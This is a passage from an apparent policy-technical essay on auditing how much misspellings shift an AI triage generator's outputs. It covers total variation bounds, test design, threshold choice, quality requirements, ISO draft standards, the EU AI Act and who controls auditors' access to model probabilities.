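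Reachability also applies to agents that take many steps. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, an edit to the instructions shifts the distribution of the agent's next action by at most 0.01 in total variation. If the environment responds only to the actions, we can pair a 20-step run with the edit and one without it so that they stay identical with probability at least 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The edit can therefore raise the probability of reaching a forbidden state by at most about 0.18.

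### A requirement an auditor could test

For the triage generator, which replies with a single letter, a complete requirement might be:

*For at least 99% of patients' messages, no misspelling on the list shifts the probabilities of the three recommendations by more than 0.05 in total variation.*

An auditor would need the following details to test it.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | 300 messages, drawn at random by the auditor from those the service received |
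| Perturbation set | 200 misspellings of each message, made by a public program that leaves numbers alone and skips any misspelling that forms another word |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no cut-off for unlikely tokens, same model version and serving software as for patients |
| Level of measurement | Whole reply, which is A, B or C |
| Divergence | Total variation, with the factor ½ |
| Threshold | r = 0.05 |
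| Access | Probabilities of the three letters after any prompt the auditor submits |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Type of claim | Worst case over the listed misspellings, for 99% of messages |

The test takes 60,300 queries, one for each original and edited message. If all 300 messages pass, the auditor can state the claim with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for 300 random prompts without a failure. The auditor should also repeat some of the unedited messages, because a limit of 0.05 is hard to check if server load alone moves the probabilities by 0.03.

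Changing one entry can change the verdict. With the typo in the running example, the message fails at temperature 1 and passes at temperature 0.

The requirement covers patients' accidental errors. It doesn't cover paraphrases, misspellings that aren't on the list, or up to 1% of messages, where the shift could be as large as 1. A claim about attackers would need a much larger set and a proof, and the known proofs for large models work by hiding most of the prompt. For a generator that writes free text, the table would also need to list the classes of advice.

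### What a buyer gets from the bound

The bound is a single number that covers every kind of error. The right metric for a performance test depends on the use, as examples from Tamponi and colleagues show. A video filter for children should avoid showing harmful videos even if it blocks some good ones, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A total variation bound of 0.05 limits the rise in both missed cases and false alarms, so the buyer doesn't have to choose between them before the audit.

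According to the draft of Part 3, tests that compare outputs can also run on data without labels, so nobody needs to know the right answers. In the triage audit, this means a doctor doesn't have to judge the advice for 60,000 misspelt messages.

The bound also covers a filter that a hospital adds after buying the generator, as long as the filter doesn't read the edited message. An accuracy test run by the developer gives the hospital no such guarantee.

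### Stable and wrong

The most obvious objection to the audit is that a system can pass with a shift of zero by telling every patient to stay at home. In practice, a developer is more likely to pass by making the advice more random. Raising the triage temperature from 1 to 3 cuts the shift caused by the typo from 0.10 to 0.037, which is within the limit. But the generator then tells this patient to see a doctor today only 46% of the time, down from 70%, and to stay at home 24% of the time, up from 10%.

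The existing standards have the same weakness. The draft of Part 3 also describes a test in which a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold when conditions change. A system that is always wrong passes this test because its performance cannot drop. ISO avoids the problem by treating robustness as building on a separate measure of performance.

A distributional bound also needs a separate quality requirement. Suppose this requirement limits unsafe advice, as judged by doctors, to 2% of replies to the original messages. Together, the two requirements limit unsafe advice to 8% of replies, even for the worst listed misspelling of each message. The 8% is the sum of the 2% limit on the original messages, the 5% shift that the bound permits and 1% for messages the bound may not cover. The bound alone would allow any rate of unsafe advice on original and misspelt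 messages, while the quality requirement would still leave the rate on misspelt messages unlimited. The European plan already has a place for each requirement, since accuracy and robustness are separate parts of the same series.

The developer could instead measure unsafe advice directly on misspelt messages. This is the better test if doctors can label enough replies and everyone agrees on what counts as unsafe, because it would show whether the true rate is 3% or 8%. The bound is useful when labels are scarce, or when buyers will use the replies in ways the developer can't foresee. For very rare harms, the buyer would need a limit on the maximum divergence instead, since an allowance of 0.05 is far larger than the original rate.

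### Choosing the threshold

Nobody has established what a safe r is. The draft of Part 3 requires organizations to base thresholds on the task, the context and existing good practice, and to justify them in writing. If they set no threshold at the start of a project, they have to set one during development in light of a baseline performance evaluation. A developer could therefore measure its own generator first and choose an r slightly above the result. There is hardly any good practice on divergences to compare this choice with.

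One way to choose r is to start from the harm. Total variation is the easiest measure to use because it equals the share of replies that differ when replies from the two distributions are paired to match as often as possible. If 10,000 patients a year misspell a word and r = 0.05 holds for all of them, on average at most 500 would get a different recommendation because of the misspelling. A clinic can decide whether that is acceptable. A limit of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence must first be converted to total variation, which Pinsker's inequality bounds at about 0.07, or 700 patients.

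Another way to set the threshold is to start from what current models can do. In the study by Yang and colleagues, paraphrasing one sentence shifted the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.10 to 0.36 on average, which for the clinic would mean 1,000 to 3,600 patients. A threshold that this model could pass would need to be at least 0.10, and possibly much higher. A threshold based on harm might exclude every available model, which would be useful to know but would make it hard to get the threshold adopted as an industry standard.

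A regulator could postpone the choice by using the bound only to compare systems. ISO already does this for some measures in the draft, such as an estimate of a local Lipschitz constant, which it advises using to rank models rather than as an absolute assessment. A regulator could rank generators by their largest measured shift without setting a threshold, as long as each was tested with the same prompts, edits and settings. However, the always-wrong system would rank as the most robust, so this approach also needs a minimum standard of quality.

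### Who controls the access

The audit above requires the auditor to read three probabilities after any prompt. If the company returns only sampled replies, the auditor needs about 380 million of them to measure all 60,000 shifts to within 0.05 at the same confidence. Whether an outsider can run the test therefore depends on the interface the company offers. Most services in the OpenRouter test returned no probabilities.

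Developers have all the access they need for their own tests, and under the AI Act the provider has to arrange the conformity assessment. Anyone checking the result depends on the provider for the messages, the probabilities and the details of the serving software. A standard could require companies to supply these to an auditor, perhaps through a private interface. The auditor would then have to confirm that the private interface and the public service run the same model. The results of Gao and colleagues on commercial services show that a mismatch is a real concern.

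The result also no longer applies once the company updates the model. The draft of Part 3 requires regular tests during operation against the same thresholds, with a frequency that depends on the risk. Between audits, an outside auditor could use a cheap detector like the one by Chauvin and colleagues to tell when to repeat the full test.
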